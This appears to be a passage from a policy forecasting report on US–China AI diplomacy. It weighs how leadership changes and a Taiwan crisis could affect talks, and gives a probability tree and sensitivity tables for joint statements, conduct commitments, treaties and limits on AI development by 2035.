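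If the American lead in AI shrinks, Washington could become more interested in limits and Beijing less interested. Friedman adds that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American advantage as containment.

The governments' actions in November fit this account. Washington tightened its chip rules in the same week that the presidents discussed guardrails, and Beijing protested but kept talking. Competition has not prevented the two governments from making small promises, but there is no comparable evidence that they can agree to a limit while competing. A limit could become harder to reach if the lead grows or shrinks.

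### New leaders and a crisis over Taiwan

In Shenzhen, Trump praised his "very special relationship" with Xi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An understanding that depends on two men is likely to weaken when one of them leaves office. After Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, 16 months passed before the United States and China agreed to resume talks on AI. A similar gap after Trump's term ends in January 2029 would last until the middle of 2030.

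Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which leaves Trump less room to deliver what he promises Xi, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The result slightly improves a treaty's chances in the Senate. A Democratic majority means at least 51 senators, because a Republican vice president breaks ties, so a united caucus would need at most 16 Republicans to reach two-thirds, instead of 20. The majority would also decide when the Senate votes, but it may not want to give Trump a diplomatic success.

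A Taiwan crisis would do the most damage in the short term. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of talks and cooperation with the United States, including climate talks. The climate talks resumed after about three months, but high-level military contacts took more than a year to recover. China could easily do the same to an AI dialogue. Smaller shocks have done less damage. A spying scandal led Nvidia's chief executive to resign shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, but Trump and Xi still discussed AI there.

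In the longer term, a frightening but bloodless crisis over Taiwan might instead produce a commitment on military AI, as the Cuban missile crisis led Washington and Moscow to set up their first hotline eight months later. A war would not produce one, and it could also destroy the chip factories that any count of computing power depends on. Friedman adds that Taiwan and the other suppliers have their own interests and would bargain for security guarantees, so even a peaceful settlement could take longer than the two presidents expect.

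### A probability tree for a limit on development

The tree covers 1,000 imagined futures up to the end of 2035 and shows how many include the United States and China agreeing to limit AI development. All its numbers are judgements. "Alarm" means that both governments treat loss of control as an urgent danger, which the incidents of 2026 did not lead them to do.

- Both governments become alarmed: 500 futures
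  - They agree on an informal limit first: 200
    - A treaty with a limit follows: 40
    - No treaty follows: 160
  - They agree on no informal limit: 300
    - They make a treaty directly: 30
    - They agree on no limit at all: 270
- They do not both become alarmed: 500 futures
  - They agree on an informal limit anyway: 20
  - They agree on no limit: 480

An informal limit appears in 220 futures, or 22 percent. That is higher than Plan A's 3 to 15 percent because a short or partial pause counts here. A treaty with a limit appears in 70 futures, or 7 percent. An informal limit comes first in 40 of those 70, so if there is a treaty, the chance that an informal limit precedes it is 57 percent.

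Two of the tree's inputs are based loosely on past arms control. The first is a one-in-five chance that an informal limit leads to a treaty. This is well below the share among the famous cases, because those cases leave out forgotten failures and because no negotiations on an AI treaty are under way. The second is a 10 percent chance of a direct treaty, which allows for something like the Washington Naval Treaty, though an AI limit is harder to verify than a limit on battleships.

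The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value and range | Informal limit by end of 2035 | Treaty with a limit by end of 2035 | Informal limit first, if there is a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments become alarmed | 50% (30–70%) | 15–29% | 4–10% | 57% |
| Alarmed governments agree on an informal limit | 40% (20–60%) | 12–32% | 6–8% | 33–75% |
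| Governments agree on one without alarm | 4% (2–10%) | 21–25% | 7% | 57% |
| A treaty follows the informal limit | 20% (10–40%) | 22% | 5–11% | 40–73% |
| Alarmed governments make a treaty directly | 10% (5–20%) | 22% | 6–10% | 40–73% |

Whether an informal agreement or a treaty comes first depends most on whether alarmed governments would accept an informal limit. Governments that trust each other too little to pause without inspectors would have to negotiate a treaty or go without a limit. In this model, an alarm does not affect which comes first, because it makes both routes to a treaty more likely in the same proportion. The chance of a treaty depends slightly more on what happens after an informal limit than on whether there is an alarm.

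The results move much further if several inputs are wrong in the same direction. The chance that the informal limit comes first falls to 11 percent when every input is set to the least favourable end of its range, and rises to 92 percent when every input is set to the most favourable end. The estimate of 57 percent therefore only weakly suggests that the informal limit will come first.

### The answers at each level

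The order is much less uncertain for the other two levels. Washington and Beijing have already made joint statements, so any future treaty will come after one. At the middle level, officials who are already talking could set up a working incident channel and publish a rule on military AI. All the figures below are judgements, and those in the column on limits come from the tree, except the 2030 figure.

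| Question | Joint statement | Commitment on conduct | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal agreement first, if a treaty is ever made | Certain | 95% (85–99%) | 57% (33–75%) |
| The same, with a common position before it | Under 5% | 14% (5–30%) | 23% (10–45%) |
| Informal agreement by end of 2030 | Reached | 70% (50–85%) | 8% (3–15%) |
| Informal agreement by end of 2035 | Reached | 85% (70–95%) | 22% (12–32%) |
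| The same, with a common position before it | Under 5% | 13% (5–25%) | 9% (4–18%) |
| Treaty by end of 2035 | 12% (4–25%) | 10% (3–20%) | 7% (4–11%) |
| The same, after a common position and an informal agreement | Under 1% | About 1% | About 2% |

The 12 percent in the first column is the chance of any Senate-approved AI treaty between the two countries, because a treaty counts at every level its content reaches. That is about half the 25 percent that Metaculus users gave for 2035. Their question may include binding agreements that bypass the Senate, and they answered it before a year of summits in which neither president publicly proposed a treaty.

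Requiring a common position first lowers the table's figures most at the middle level. The assumed chance that the bloc settles its aims first is only 15 percent there, because a hotline needs no allies, and 40 percent for a limit, which needs the chip suppliers. If Washington regularly consulted the suppliers before each round of the dialogue, 70 percent would be a fairer assumption for a limit, and the chance of the whole sequence, given a treaty with a limit, would rise from 23 to 40 percent.
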